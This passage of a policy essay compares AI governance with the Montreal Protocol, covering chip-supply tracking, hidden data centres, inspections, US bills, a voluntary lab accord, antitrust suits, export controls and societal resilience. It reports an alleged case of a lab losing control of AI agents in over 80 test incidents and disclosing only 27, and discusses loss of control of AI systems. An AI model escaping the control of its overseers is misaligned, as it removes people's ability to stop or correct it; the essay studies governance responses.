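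The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They considered only whether this was technically possible, not whether governments would agree.

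Chips that already exist are harder to control. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A million H100s could be split among 100 sites of that size, which satellites might miss.

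Small hidden sites matter more for AI than small hidden factories did for CFCs. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so a plant that made 1 per cent of the world's CFCs could do only about 1 per cent of the damage. A dangerous AI model might need only one site with enough chips, and better algorithms reduce the number required. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today and that number halves each year, it will fall below the satellite limit in less than four years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other controls do.

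Inspectors at declared sites could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work a company says it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Checks strong enough to catch active deception are not yet feasible.

Limits on chips would also not stop researchers from improving algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes restricting research on algorithms as well as chips. The Montreal Protocol did not have to restrict chemical research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training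 code, and warns that some are not ready for use.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only months. This weakens any rule aimed at a few leading companies, because others may soon release something comparable. A limit on training would also cover open-weight developers, since they too need large numbers of chips, but it could not recall models already released. People can copy those models indefinitely, whereas CFCs in the air decay over decades. Newer models may make the old ones less useful, however.

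### Lawsuits, bills and a voluntary accord

In 1987 the NRDC's court settlement with EPA gave American CFC producers a reason to want a treaty.

California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, creates less pressure of this kind. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, so the orders and the claim on profits could matter far more.

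The NRDC sued a regulator whose decision would bind a whole industry by a fixed date, whereas California is suing one company over its own conduct. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and said it wanted safety standards for the entire industry. A company that faces rules its rivals do not has a reason to want common rules, as DuPont did.

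Congress could apply broader pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | The government could require them |
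| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | None described |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None described |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Their outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem.

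If Congress passes none of the AI bills, no federal duty or deadline comparable to EPA's in 1987 will force a decision.

For now the federal government relies partly on voluntary commitments. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). DuPont's pledge in the 1970s to stop making CFCs was similarly open-ended.

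Antitrust law makes it riskier for AI companies to agree on limits among themselves. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Four subscribers sued the companies the following week, arguing that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of what customers pay for. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

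The suit may therefore push companies to ask governments for a common limit, as CFC producers did. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed that the biggest AI companies were already "clamoring for regulation". Their support for regulation does not show how strict a rule they would accept. American CFC producers supported a limit on growth in 1986 but still called the 1987 cuts unnecessary.

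### Export controls without a way to join

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could escape the treaty's trade restrictions by meeting its limits. The American and Chinese export controls of 2026 are instead meant to protect national security and technological advantage, and they offer no general exemption to countries that accept limits on AI.

Lawfare reported in October that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The episode showed that a government can quickly stop the supply of a closed model. In October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, which China could hardly take back.

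Governments could use the same tools to support a treaty. The countries that control the chip supply could sell only to those that accepted inspections, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose a similar presumption against transfers outside the agreement. China would have reason to distrust a supply controlled by other countries, and might respond by making its own chips. Chips also reach China despite existing controls. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he had not known the company's chips were reaching China through a firm called Megaspeed.

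### Building resilience instead

Some people would rather prepare society for powerful AI than restrict it. Their strongest argument is that limits may fail because rivals refuse to join, inspectors miss small sites, or downloadable models spread a dangerous ability within months. If the ability is going to arrive anyway, hospitals, power companies and governments will need defences. They can start building them now, without a treaty, and the defences will work wherever an attack comes from.

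*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that a security plan that depends on AI slowing down could fail if progress is sudden. It argues for preparing before stronger attackers appear. Better software and faster detection of disease would be useful even if the forecasts prove too high. Staying indoors to avoid the effects of a predicted ozone loss would have brought less benefit if the prediction had been wrong.

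Hodel's hats and sunscreen would not have protected crops or fish, and defences against AI can also be narrow. Software updates do not stop an engineered disease, and neither they nor vaccines would restore control over an AI system that people could no longer stop. Resilience therefore works better against cyberattacks than against an irreversible loss of control.

The objection that people would not follow the advice is weaker for AI. Sun protection depended on the daily habits of millions of people, while a software company can fix a flaw once and send the update to everyone. Many organisations are slow to install updates, but governments can set standards for the most important organisations.

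The complaint about fairness applies more directly to AI. A small hospital would have to pay for protection against a danger created by far richer companies, and poorer countries might not be able to afford that protection. Liability like that in the SAFE AI Act could move some of the cost back to developers.

Defending against attacks that use AI is harder in one respect than protecting people from the ultraviolet light that ozone loss lets through, because attackers adapt to defences. It is easier in another, because AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, whereas making more CFCs would not have improved sun protection.

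Resilience and limits can also support each other. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to strengthen their systems against a new model, and attackers can download an equivalent after six months. The hospitals are then exposed for 12 months. They could avoid this by starting a year earlier, or a limit could delay the model by a year, which would help only if they used the time to prepare. Finke includes this kind of preparation among the possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI.

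### How far policy can change the incentives

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately than the environmental problems governments have tackled. Even according to the proposed agreement on superintelligence, the United States and China are not yet worried enough to halt development. On the evidence of 2026, AI lacks the Montreal Protocol's favourable incentives.

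But governments helped create those incentives. Companies' interest in CFC substitutes had risen and fallen with the threat of regulation. According to the Stimson Center, companies became less opposed to controls once they saw them as inevitable, and then looked for alternatives. The trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty, and the fund agreed in 1990 made it cheaper for developing countries to join.

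Governments could do some of the same for AI. They could reward developers of safer systems by requiring evidence of safety before release, fund research that makes inspections cheaper, and offer chips to countries that accept inspections. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends a workable pause by about a year.

Military rivalry would be harder to change. Military demand for halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, helped keep halon cuts out of the 1987 treaty. Governments still agreed to a phase-out three years later, but no country had expected halons to give it a lasting advantage over its rivals.
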